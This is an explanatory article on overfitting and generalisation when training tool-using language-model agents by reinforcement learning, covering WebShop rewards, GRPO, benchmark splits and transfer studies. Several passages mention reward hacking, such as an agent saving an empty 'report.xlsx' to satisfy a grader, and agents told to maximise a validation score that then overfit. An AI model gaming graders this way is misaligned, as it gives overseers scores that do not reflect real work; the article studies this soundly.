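# Overfitting and generalisation in reinforcement learning of tool-using AI agents

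## What is trained, and what counts as overfitting

Agentic reinforcement learning trains a language model to carry out tasks with tools. The model works in an environment, which is a simulated or real system such as a web shop, an office, a terminal or a code repository. It calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats this until the task ends. A grader, usually a small program, then scores the whole attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method late in an agent's development, after the model has learned from a very large body of text.

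A learner overfits when it picks up patterns that hold only in its training material. This matters for agents because, as Liu, Guan and colleagues point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), developers train them on a narrow set of environments and then deploy them far outside it. An agent can get the same high training score in a simulated shop by learning to search, compare and check, or by learning where the right product usually appears on the page.

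### One task, from instruction to reward

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.18 million products scraped from Amazon, and paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions for it. One instruction is to find black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars.

The agent starts on a search page with that instruction in its prompt. It writes some brief reasoning and an action, such as a search for waterproof black and blue sneakers. The shop returns a list of products. The agent clicks a title and gets the product's page, with buttons for the available colours. It chooses black and blue, perhaps opens the description to check the soles, and clicks "Buy", which ends the attempt. A program called the harness puts each new page into the prompt, finds the action in the model's text and passes it to the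 shop. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or in some papers a "trajectory" or "episode".

The reward is a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + [\text{price within limit}]}{\text{attributes asked} + \text{options asked} + 1}$$

The bracket is 1 if the price is low enough and 0 otherwise, and the factor in front reduces the reward if the product is clearly the wrong type. The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole) and one option (the colour), so with the price condition the denominator is 4. The reward is 1 for the right shoe and 3/4 for the right shoe in the wrong colour.

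WebShop results use two easily confused metrics. The task score is the average reward times 100, while the success rate counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1. A wrong-colour purchase contributes 75 to the task score but does not count as a success. Yao and colleagues' best trained agent had a task score of 62.4 and a success rate of 28.7%.

### The formal setting

Researchers usually write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process. In the version that Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give, the environment has a state $s_t$ at each step $t$. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which may reveal only part of that state. Its policy $\pi_\theta$, here the language model with weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to every action $a_t$ it could write. A transition function $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$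 determines what the environment does next, and a reward function $R(s_t, a_t)$ scores the step. Training searches for weights that maximise the expected total reward over rollouts $\tau$,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for a little less.

In WebShop, the state includes a list of each product's attributes that the grader uses, but the agent observes only the page. The reward is zero until the purchase.

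Older training of language models on single answers is the special case with one step. The model reads a prompt, answers, and gets a score, and its answer doesn't affect what it reads next. When an agent makes a poor first search, that changes the pages it reads afterwards, so it needs to learn how to recover as well as how to answer.

The term "state" causes confusion. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, use it for the history of actions and observations, while Zhang and colleagues use it for the full condition of the environment. The model works from the history and can learn any regularity in it, whether or not that regularity is useful.

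### How GRPO turns scores into an update

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm behind much of this work. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics problems. The algorithm samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task and gives each one an advantage, its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all $G$ rollouts. A positive advantage raises the probability of everything the model wrote in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it.

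Xi and colleagues use eight rollouts per task. If two of eight rollouts of the sneaker task succeed, and a strict grader gives 1 for a perfect purchase and 0 for anything else, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each success gets $(1 - 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73$ and each failure gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.433 = -0.58$. A program that computes the standard deviation with $G - 1 = 7$ as the divisor instead of $G = 8$ gives +1.62 and −0.54. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* does not specify which divisor to use, and *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

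Now suppose the grader gives partial credit, and all six failures score 0.75 because the agent bought the wrong colour. The advantages are still +1.73 and −0.58, because they depend only on the reward differences within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales those differences.

If all eight rollouts fail, every numerator is zero and the task contributes no reward signal. (Rane and colleagues include a small floor in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If only one of the eight succeeds, that success gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1 for each success when four succeed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, which produces larger advantages on tasks that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. This can worsen overfitting, because a lone success on a hard task is reinforced most strongly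 even though it may be a lucky guess or a grading error.

GRPO also applies the same advantage to every token in a rollout. If both successful shopping rollouts happened to click the first search result, GRPO reinforces that click along with the sensible query. More rollouts on varied tasks would average out such accidents, but not in an environment where the first result is usually the right one.

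Two other parts of the algorithm restrain the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved a set distance. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, pulls the model towards a reference copy of itself. Neither guarantees that the model keeps its old abilities. Clipping puts no hard limit on cumulative drift, as Rane and colleagues stress, and the penalty compares the model with the reference copy only on text from the training tasks.

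### The environments and benchmarks

A small set of environments and benchmarks supplies most of the published evidence.

- WebShop is the store above, with two kinds of action, searching and clicking.
- ALFWorld is a simulated house in text, where the agent must find objects, heat, cool or clean them, and put them in the right place; Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, supplied 3,553 training tasks of six types.
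- ScienceWorld, often shortened to SciWorld, has 30 tasks from elementary-school science, such as wiring up a fork to find out whether it conducts electricity, which Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, set in a text simulation of ten connected locations.
- Sokoban is an old grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one careless push can make the level impossible.
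- BabyAI is a grid world with 19 levels of rising difficulty, for which Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, wrote instructions in a small artificial subset of English.
- TextCraft, from *ADaPT* (2023), asks the agent to make a Minecraft item from a list of recipes, some of which are distractors.
- SearchQA asks factual questions that the agent answers after querying a search engine.
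- Terminal-Bench sets hard, realistic tasks on a computer's command line.
- SWE-Bench Pro sets long software-engineering problems in existing code repositories.
- Toolathlon sets long tasks that run across many everyday applications.
- τ²-Bench puts the agent in conversation with a simulated customer, and both of them can act on the system they are discussing.

### Why this training invites overfitting

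Usable environments are scarce because they need a reward signal and must allow many attempts at the same task. Liu and colleagues describe such simulators as costly to build and, for proprietary software, sometimes unavailable. In their study, they train on one environment at a time and test on three others.

Training environments hold fixed many things that vary in the real world. TextCraft, for example, has three commands: get, craft and inventory. An agent trained there sees the same command names, argument format and style of error message in every rollout, and the reward does not distinguish learning to plan in general from learning to plan only in this syntax. Each task also has a single fixed grader, and anything the grader does not check does not affect the reward.

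Small task sets also lead to repetition in training. Xi and colleagues have 3,930 training tasks for WebShop but only 444 for TextCraft. At eight rollouts per task, one pass over TextCraft yields 3,552 rollouts, and any longer run repeats the same tasks.

The general-agent stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses 10,000 tasks across 1,000 synthetic environments, with a grader that inspects the final state of each. After this stage, the score on the retail part of τ²-Bench was 9.8 points higher than at the checkpoint just before it. However, all the environments expose their tools through one protocol, and the recipe puts every tool description directly in the prompt, so tools can still be presented to the agent in the same way throughout training. *WEFT* (2026), another recipe for tool-using agents, therefore varies the harness and the way tools are disclosed as well as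 the tasks.

### What game-playing agents showed

Researchers first measured this in video games. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built CoinRun, a platform game that can generate any number of levels, and trained agents on sets of different sizes. An agent trained on 100 levels solved 99.45% of them and 66.79% of new levels from the same generator. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 89.24% and 87.58%. Using a larger network improved performance on new levels, as did standard remedies such as dropout and added randomness. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the test to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and new levels. They also trained agents on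 levels in a fixed order, roughly as earlier Atari research had done. These agents became competent on the first several levels, but tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing.

Training on more levels does not fix every failure to generalise. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully and ran to the end of the level, but they mostly ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that spreading coins over the last fifth of the level in training was enough for agents to find them anywhere. Variety helped when it broke the link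 between the coin and the right-hand end, which thousands of new layouts had left intact.

The CoinRun networks began with random weights, but a language model already has skills that further training can damage. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models in the study by Xi and colleagues, scores 67.0 on BabyAI and 28.6 on WebShop before any training on them, so training on other environments can lower those scores as well as raise them. A language model can also use a new tool immediately if the tool has a clear description, which was not possible with a game controller's 15 unlabelled actions. However, it is harder to be sure that a task is unseen. Minecraft recipes are all over the web, so a TextCraft task that is new to reinforcement learning may be familiar from pretraining.

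The starting model also determines whether learning begins at all. Liu and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose success rate on ScienceWorld stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, as one would expect when nearly every group of attempts contains only failures. They first had to train it on expert demonstrations (supervised fine-tuning). Pretraining also does not guarantee that agents generalise. According to *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), agents trained by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning both perform worse when the requests, tools and domains change, though they fail in different ways.

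### Three failures under one name

People use "overfitting" for at least three things, and the remedies differ.

The oldest sense of overfitting is failure on unseen tasks in the same environment, as in the CoinRun gap. This failure is often mild in language-model agents. When Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only the easier half of the WebShop tasks, its score on the harder test tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

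Forgetting is a loss of ability outside the training environments. In preliminary experiments across several agent environments, Liu and colleagues found that scores improved in the environments used for training but fell in others.

In the last sense, an agent overfits by relying on a regularity of the environment or the grader, as with the coin. If the regularity is a flaw in the grader that lets the agent collect reward without doing the task, this is usually called reward hacking.

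The invented scores below show how each would look after training in a shop where the right product usually comes first in the search results. The altered shop lists the results in random order.

| Test | Starting model | Agent A: fails on new tasks | Agent B: forgets | Agent C: relies on result order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 30 | 90 | 85 | 88 |
| Unseen tasks, same shop | 30 | 38 | 82 | 86 |
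| Unseen tasks, altered shop | 30 | 37 | 80 | 35 |
| Household environment | 40 | 41 | 22 | 40 |

An ordinary test split, the second row, reveals a problem only in agent A. Agent C looks like the best agent until someone shuffles the results. Agent B's score of 22 on the household tasks could just mean that the tasks are hard, so the problem is visible only when compared with the starting model's score of 40. Another agent that scored 85, 82, 80 and 40 would have learned only to shop, and it seems wrong to call that overfitting unless someone had claimed that the agent had a general skill.

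After training on BabyAI, the 7-billion-parameter model in Xi and colleagues' study fell from 28.59 to 10.25 on WebShop. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent's reliance on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step, though it also looks like forgetting. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. ALFWorld and TextCraft, like WebShop, provide no such list, yet the same agent's scores there rose slightly. After the same training, the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 15.30 to 28.36 on WebShop and fell from 13.19 to 4.50 on ALFWorld. Further comparison of these scores can't test the explanation directly, but training in a copy of BabyAI without the list would.

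## Choosing what to hold out

A held-out test runs the agent on material that training did not use. It exposes a bad habit only if the habit stops working on that material. In the invented scores above, for instance, only the shop with shuffled results exposed agent C. Interpreting a test score therefore requires knowing what changed between training and test.

Papers differ widely in what they hold out. The survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025) compares two papers that evaluate household agents and call the result generalisation. One varies the indoor settings in which the agent picks up and places objects, and the other covers navigation indoors and outdoors.

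### Five levels of test

The mildest test, which Liu and colleagues call the most basic generalisation test, uses new tasks in the training environment. A good score rules out memorised answers to individual tasks but not much else, because the held-out tasks share much of their setup with the training tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) list what such a split leaves unchanged: the tool schemas (the names, parameters and formats of the tools), the task templates, and the way the grader parses an answer. If a grader checks only that a file called "report.xlsx" exists, for example, an agent that has learned to save an empty file under that name will score as well on the held-out tasks as on the training tasks.

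Official splits can test generalisation less severely than their names suggest. ALFWorld has six groups of tasks and ScienceWorld has ten. ALFWorld's "valid-unseen" split and ScienceWorld's test split hold out tasks within these groups, which keeps the test tasks very similar to the training tasks, as *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) points out. That paper instead holds out whole groups, training on the easier ones and testing on the harder ones. This is a more severe test, but because the held-out tasks are also harder, the starting model's score is again needed for comparison.

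A developer can also keep the tasks the same and change the harness or the tool interface. Renaming the tools or moving the agent to a different control loop will catch an agent that has memorised a syntax. The test is fair only if training never included the same kinds of change. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, for instance, none of the variation patterns in the 880 test samples occur in the 6,050 training samples. The developer also has to run the starting model under both setups, since the new one may simply be harder to use. This test can't catch an agent that exploits the tasks or the grader, because neither has changed.

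A new environment has its own state, tools, tasks and grader. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends splitting by environment as well as by task, and suggests holding out websites for web agents. This exposes reliance on one site's layout or one grader's quirks, provided that the new environment differs substantially from the training ones. Liu and colleagues formally require only that the training and test sets share no environment, $\mathcal{E}^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{E}^{\text{eval}} = \emptyset$. Their four environments differ a great deal, but two shops that run the same code under different names would also meet this requirement.

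Testing the agent in a new environment without help measures what carried over from its original training. If the agent first receives a few demonstrations, the score also reflects how quickly it adapts.

Testing the agent on a new kind of work is even more demanding. For example, the developer might train it on office tasks and test it on software repositories. Any improvement on the repositories then can't come from facts or conventions specific to office tasks. It can still come from simple changes, such as finishing attempts that the starting model abandoned, and the developer can't tell these from better planning by the score alone.

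Finally, the developer can use a benchmark that came out after they had collected the training data. They can't have copied its tasks or shaped the data around them, because the tasks weren't yet published. However, a new benchmark may have an old format or draw on public code that was in the starting model's pretraining data, so the release date is best treated as an extra condition that can strengthen any of the other tests. A new benchmark in a familiar format gives better protection against copying than an old benchmark of a new kind of work, but weaker evidence of a general skill.

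*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the training material. An agent that books flights should be tested under changed conditions, such as a redesigned website. A general web agent should be tested on unseen tasks, and an agent for every purpose on unseen domains. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that the paper examined, only five had a suitable held-out set or a stated plan for one, including just one of the eight meant to cover a whole domain.

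### Rules that keep a test clean

A benchmark stops being held out once its scores influence training. Suppose a developer runs ten checkpoints, each with a true success rate of 70%, on a benchmark of 89 tasks. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 89}$, or about 4.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 7.5 points above the true rate, and a developer who reports that score will report a gain that doesn't exist. Real checkpoints from one run share many of their successes and failures, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it.

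For this reason, no score from an external benchmark may guide the reward, the hyperparameters, the choice of checkpoint or the decision to stop training. The developer can make these choices using unseen held-in tasks, or fix them in advance. The same rule applies to the choice of starting model, which is easy to forget. A developer who picks a model because it does well on a benchmark has already used that benchmark, although this choice tends to raise the baseline as well as the final score.

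The developer should separately check for task overlap by comparing every training task, and any demonstrations used for supervised fine-tuning, with every benchmark task. This check should look for tasks with a common origin as well as exact copies. Shared tools are less serious and often hard to avoid, since many environments use the same public tool servers. The developer should still report them, because a gain with familiar tools is weaker evidence of generalisation than the same gain with unfamiliar ones.

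The starting model and the trained model must also run under the same harness, with the same sampling settings, time limits and treatment of crashed runs. Even the order of the tasks can matter. WebArena, a benchmark built on clones of six websites, limits how often a user may post on its copy of Reddit. According to *AI Agents That Matter*, posting tasks are much more likely to fail if an evaluation runs them one after another. The same paper found that the developers of two agents had marked some failed tasks as successes and left a few tasks out.

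### Trained on office work, tested on code

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has published two studies that follow most of these rules. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its data teaches general skills, and it ran nearly all the evaluations itself.

In the office study, Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of which are active at a time. They began with 430 tasks and dropped 27 that depended on rate-limited outside services or did not run reliably. They trained on 363 of the remaining tasks and held out the other 40. The tasks cover 27 categories of professional work, such as spreadsheets, calendars, web search and file handling, and none involves software engineering. A successful rollout typically takes 30 to 40 turns of tool use.

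The starting model rarely solved these tasks, even in four attempts, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given it little to learn from. The researchers therefore had another open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, generate rollouts on the training tasks, and fine-tuned Qwen on 3,000 rollouts that scored above 0.9. They then ran one pass of reinforcement learning over the same 363 tasks using GSPO, which resembles GRPO but clips updates per rollout instead of per token.

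The scores below are percentages for a single attempt, under each benchmark's own scoring. BFCL-V4 is the fourth version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well a model calls functions.

| Test | What differs from training | Starting model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 unseen held-in tasks | Tasks only | 10.0 | 27.5 | +17.5 |
| Toolathlon | Tasks and graders, with some tools shared | 22.2 | 31.8 | +9.6 |
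| τ²-Bench | Conversations with a simulated customer | 54.8 | 60.1 | +5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Function-calling tests | 55.7 | 59.2 | +3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering in repositories | 20.5 | 26.3 | +5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Hard command-line tasks | 44.9 | 47.7 | +2.8 |

Mehta and colleagues treat the first row only as a check that the training pipeline works. They used no tasks or graders from the five external benchmarks in training, and no external score influenced the reward, the hyperparameters, the choice of checkpoint or when training stopped.

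Toolathlon is a partial exception. The researchers disclose that they considered its leaderboard when they chose the starting model's family and the model that supplied the demonstrations. Toolathlon also inspired their task collection, which reuses some of its tool servers and schemas. The largest external gain is on this benchmark, and part of that gain may come from training with some of the same tools.

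SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence. The 5.8-point gain there can't come from familiarity with a calendar tool's schema or a grader that inspects spreadsheets. However, although training excluded software engineering, it included terminals and bash, the command language that coding agents also use, so the agent had practised with some of the same tools. Even so, the gain on Terminal-Bench 2, where command-line practice should help most, was the smallest.

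The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused these gains. The model had first been trained to imitate thousands of successful rollouts from a different model, which could have taught it useful general habits. Mehta and colleagues did not design the experiment to separate the effects of the two stages, but a score for the checkpoint between them would help. The reward also set a minimum score for effort in weak rollouts, so the agent may partly have learned to attempt and finish more tasks.

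In the companion paper, *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) acknowledge further gaps. They did not compare the office tasks with an equal budget of coding tasks, so it is unclear whether office work was an efficient way to improve coding. They also accept that broad changes in persistence, exploration or instruction following could explain part of the gain.

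The averages also hide some losses. On BFCL-V4, scores for agentic and multi-turn tasks rose by about five points, while the hallucination score fell slightly. Performance got worse when Mehta and colleagues continued training for a second and third pass, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting to the 363 tasks. The transfer they report therefore comes from one short run, and more training on the same tasks may not increase it.

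### Trained on code, tested on six benchmarks

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, left out the imitation stage and trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks. In 1,000 of these tasks, the agent changes a real code repository, and in the other 700 it produces something in a terminal environment. The training harness gave the agent only a bash command line, in the style of mini-swe-agent, a small open-source harness.

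The evaluation ran four benchmarks in mini-swe-agent and the others in two unfamiliar harnesses, Terminus 2 and Claude Code. DeepSWE consists of requests for new features in existing repositories. SWE-Marathon requires the agent to build complete systems, such as a clone of a commercial product, and allows up to ten hours. An asterisk marks a benchmark released after Surge AI collected the training data.

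| Benchmark | Tasks | Harness | Departure from training | Starting model (%) | Trained model (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | mini-swe-agent | Same format | 60.1 | 64.8 | +4.7 |
| DeepSWE* | 113 | mini-swe-agent | Larger features | 31.0 | 43.4 | +12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | Terminus 2 | Same format, unseen harness | 67.4 | 82.0 | +14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3* | 74 | mini-swe-agent | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4 | 12.1 | +10.7 |
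| Terminal-Bench 4* | 66 | mini-swe-agent | As Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0 | 7.6 | +7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon* | 20 | Claude Code | Multi-hour tasks, unseen harness | 5.0 | 25.0 | +20.0 |

The protocol is stricter than the office study's. The researchers decided in advance to report the final checkpoint, and they tuned no hyperparameters on any benchmark. They compared every training task with all six benchmarks and found no overlapping or derived tasks. They also state that they evaluated on no other benchmarks. This matters because a developer who ran twenty benchmarks and published only the best six could make a weak training run look good.

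The release dates make copying very unlikely for four of the benchmarks. These are not four separate results, though, because Terminal-Bench 4 is Terminal-Bench 3 with eight tasks removed and 19 others corrected. The dates also apply only to Surge AI's training tasks, not to what the starting model had read earlier. That model's scores of 0 to 5% on three of the newer benchmarks suggest that it had not memorised many solutions.

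Shared format limits the conclusion more. The training tasks follow the formats of Terminal-Bench and the SWE-bench family, which includes SWE-Bench Pro, and all six tests consist of coding and other technical work at a computer. The study is therefore evidence of transfer to new environments within one broad kind of work. Scores rose by 4.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and by between 7.6 and 20.0 on the other four benchmarks. If the agent had merely learned the two training formats, the benchmarks that share them should have shown the largest gains. The starting scores differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gains do not shrink as the tests become less similar to the training tasks.

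The evidence on unfamiliar harnesses is weaker than it appears in the table. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the researchers didn't run the starting model themselves but used a public score of 67.4% from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, which had tested it under the same harness. A second firm, Vals AI, obtained 67.0%, so the score seems sound. However, two laboratories can get different results from the same model and harness. On DeepSWE, the starting model's public score was 31.0%, while Surge AI's own run gave 26.5%. A difference of that size could explain part of a 14.6-point gain, but not all of it.

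The firm ran both models on SWE-Marathon, where the 20-point gain amounts to four tasks, from one solved out of 20 to five. The harness and the benchmark also changed together, so neither result isolates the effect of the harness. That would require running both models on one benchmark with both the old and new harnesses.

On Terminal-Bench 3, eight of the trained model's 74 runs failed because of the harness, and the researchers left them out of the score. Counting them as failures lowers the result slightly, from 12.1% to 10.8%. Excluding them would matter more if the model had crashed often, since crashes may be more common on long and difficult tasks.

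The improvement is statistically significant when pooled over the separate task sets. That calculation accounts for chance variation in the evaluation but not in training, because each study had only one training run. A run with a different random seed might transfer more or less. The two studies used different models and training tasks, and all eleven external scores rose, so luck is unlikely to explain the direction of the change. The studies don't show which training data is better. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by 5.8 points after office training and by 4.7 after coding training, but the first model started at 20.5% and the second at 60.1%. Replication by an outside group would also be valuable, since a firm that sells data has an obvious reason to publish the runs that worked.

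### Environments built to match the benchmarks

Developers can overfit to a benchmark without copying any of its tasks. In mid-2024, the leading agent on WebArena was STeP, which solved 35.8% of the tasks, over 10 points more than the next-best agent. *AI Agents That Matter* found that STeP's developers had written policies by hand for the benchmark's specific tasks. To reach a user's profile on the Reddit clone, for example, the agent added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. Such policies were reasonable for developers who wanted reusable procedures for known tasks, but STeP's score would mislead anyone who used the leaderboard to choose an agent for new websites.

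In reinforcement learning, the same thing can happen indirectly when developers build training environments that resemble a benchmark. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised this possibility in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He had heard that every company has teams that produce new environments. He said that people want a model to score impressively at release, so they ask what training would help with those tests. He thought this often happened inadvertently. Together with poor generalisation, he said, it could explain why models do so well on hard tests and then make basic mistakes in ordinary use.

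Sutskever compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every technique. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does well, and in his view will probably have the better career. Patel summarised the point by saying that the human researchers are doing the real reward hacking. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a year-end essay reposted as *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026) that laboratories inevitably build environments close to the areas that benchmarks cover, and that "Training on the test set is a new art form."

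In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a different account of why companies build environments. Patel had asked him why they put so much effort into teaching models to use particular programs such as Slack. Speaking only for Anthropic, he said the goal was to collect a broad range of data so that the model would generalise, as had happened in pretraining. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of literary text and generalised poorly, and generalisation began with GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web. He expected reinforcement learning to follow the same course as it spread from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

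Neither man offered measurements, and both could be right, since a company may aim for breadth and still use well-known benchmarks to choose which environments to build first. If the gains come from breadth, scores should also rise on tests that nobody had in mind while building the environments, but if the environments mainly imitate benchmarks, the gains should be concentrated near those benchmarks. A new benchmark can help distinguish these explanations, but only if its tasks also differ in kind from those on older ones.

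This worry may sometimes be overdone. Researchers have reused the same machine-learning benchmarks for years, yet improvements on them have largely held up on fresh test data. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that this is because successful recipes are short. In their experiments, an AI agent developed models on eight datasets while it could see scores on a validation set. A fresh agent then received a description of the recipe in at most 32 tokens and largely reproduced the performance without the validation set or the first agent's code. A description that short can hold little information specific to one validation set.

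They build on a standard bound. Suppose a selection process can end in only $M$ possible models, fixed before anyone looks at the validation data, and that data has $n$ examples. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the measured and true error rates of every one of those models differ by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With ten candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 2.4 points for 5,000 examples but 18 points for 89. Typical errors are smaller than this worst-case limit, but it shows why a benchmark with few tasks can be reused much less.

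Bertran and colleagues also made their agents overfit by giving them access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never seen. These advantages disappeared when a fresh agent tried to reproduce them from a short description.

This result is only somewhat reassuring about agent training. The smallest validation sets in those experiments had 5,000 examples, whereas the benchmarks in Surge AI's coding study have between 20 and 731 tasks. More importantly, the agents chose a training recipe for fixed data. A developer who writes hundreds of environments in the style of a benchmark can carry far more information from that benchmark into training than 32 tokens can hold.

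Even a clean benchmark score matters only if it predicts performance beyond the benchmark itself. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that nobody really cares about standard reinforcement learning benchmarks such as Atari games, which stand in for a "hidden challenge problem" that papers almost never specify. Readers therefore can't tell what an improvement means for the problem they do care about. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) similarly observes that researchers rarely check whether a benchmark represents the real problem. Because Vinitsky is writing about algorithms intended for any problem, and doubts that the field can agree on one target, he would test on very many benchmarks, while accepting that they might all be poor proxies. For tool-using agents, this approach would fail if developers had built training environments to resemble most of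 those benchmarks.

Developers of tool-using agents often have a more specific target than inventors of algorithms. A retailer that wants an agent to handle refunds can hold out real refund cases. Similarly, *AI Agents That Matter* suggests testing the leading agents from a web-shopping benchmark on Amazon. It would be sensible to collect real cases before building any environments, and to have someone outside the environment team keep them until training ends.

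## Calculating and reporting transfer

Transfer is the change in an agent's score on a held-out environment that training causes. Researchers with several environments usually set it out in a transfer matrix. They train a separate copy of the starting model in each environment and test every copy in all of them. If $S_{ij}$ is the score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, and $b_j$ is the starting model's score in $j$, then the transfer from $i$ to $j$ is

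$$T_{ij} = S_{ij} - b_j, \qquad i \neq j.$$

The diagonal of the matrix, where $i = j$, contains the held-in gains.

Xi and colleagues produced two such matrices, one each for the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They gave each trained agent eight attempts at every test task, with up to 20 turns per attempt, and averaged the results. These are the scores for the larger model.

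| Trained in | ALFWorld | BabyAI | SearchQA | TextCraft | WebShop | Held-in gain | Mean held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.56 | 67.00 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 28.59 | | |
| ALFWorld | 92.00 | 72.91 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 34.31 | +65.44 | +3.13 |
| BabyAI | 28.13 | 88.79 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 10.25 | +21.79 | −3.23 |
| SearchQA | 16.75 | 80.33 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 47.07 | +14.93 | +5.91 |
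| TextCraft | 31.50 | 77.95 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 38.30 | +47.25 | +6.65 |
| WebShop | 24.13 | 79.21 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 86.50 | +57.91 | +4.75 |

The mean held-in gain is $(57.91 + 14.93 + 47.25 + 65.44 + 21.79)/5 = 41.5$ points, and the mean of the 20 held-out changes is 3.4 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the means are 50.7 and 3.3 points. In both cases, the mean gain was at least twelve times as large in the training environment as elsewhere, though the mean change elsewhere was still positive.

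### What the averages hide

The BabyAI row shows why the mean isn't enough. The agent lost 18.34 points on WebShop, while its other held-out scores changed by −1.78, +5.62 and +1.57, but the held-out mean of −3.23 suggests mild forgetting everywhere. Xi and colleagues also report an overall average that includes the held-in gain. For this agent it is +1.77, which on its own would suggest that BabyAI training was slightly beneficial.

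The average held-out change depends heavily on which environments the researchers included, as the column averages show. BabyAI scores rose by an average of 10.6 points when the agent trained in another environment, which accounts for 62% of the total held-out gain. Without the BabyAI column, the mean held-out change falls from 3.4 points to 1.7. SearchQA and ALFWorld scores fell by an average of 0.1 and 1.4 points, respectively. Xi and colleagues suggest that skills transfer readily to BabyAI and TextCraft because these environments need little background knowledge.

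The columns also use different units. WebShop and BabyAI have dense rewards, which can give partial credit, while the other three score only success or failure. A ten-point gain on ALFWorld means the agent completed more tasks, but on WebShop it may mean the agent made better purchases that were still not fully correct.

Changes in individual held-out environments range from −18.34 to +18.48, both on WebShop. The March 2026 preprint described transfer to unseen environments as "weaker" than transfer within one environment. The ICML version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, instead calls it "unstable", which fits the matrix better.

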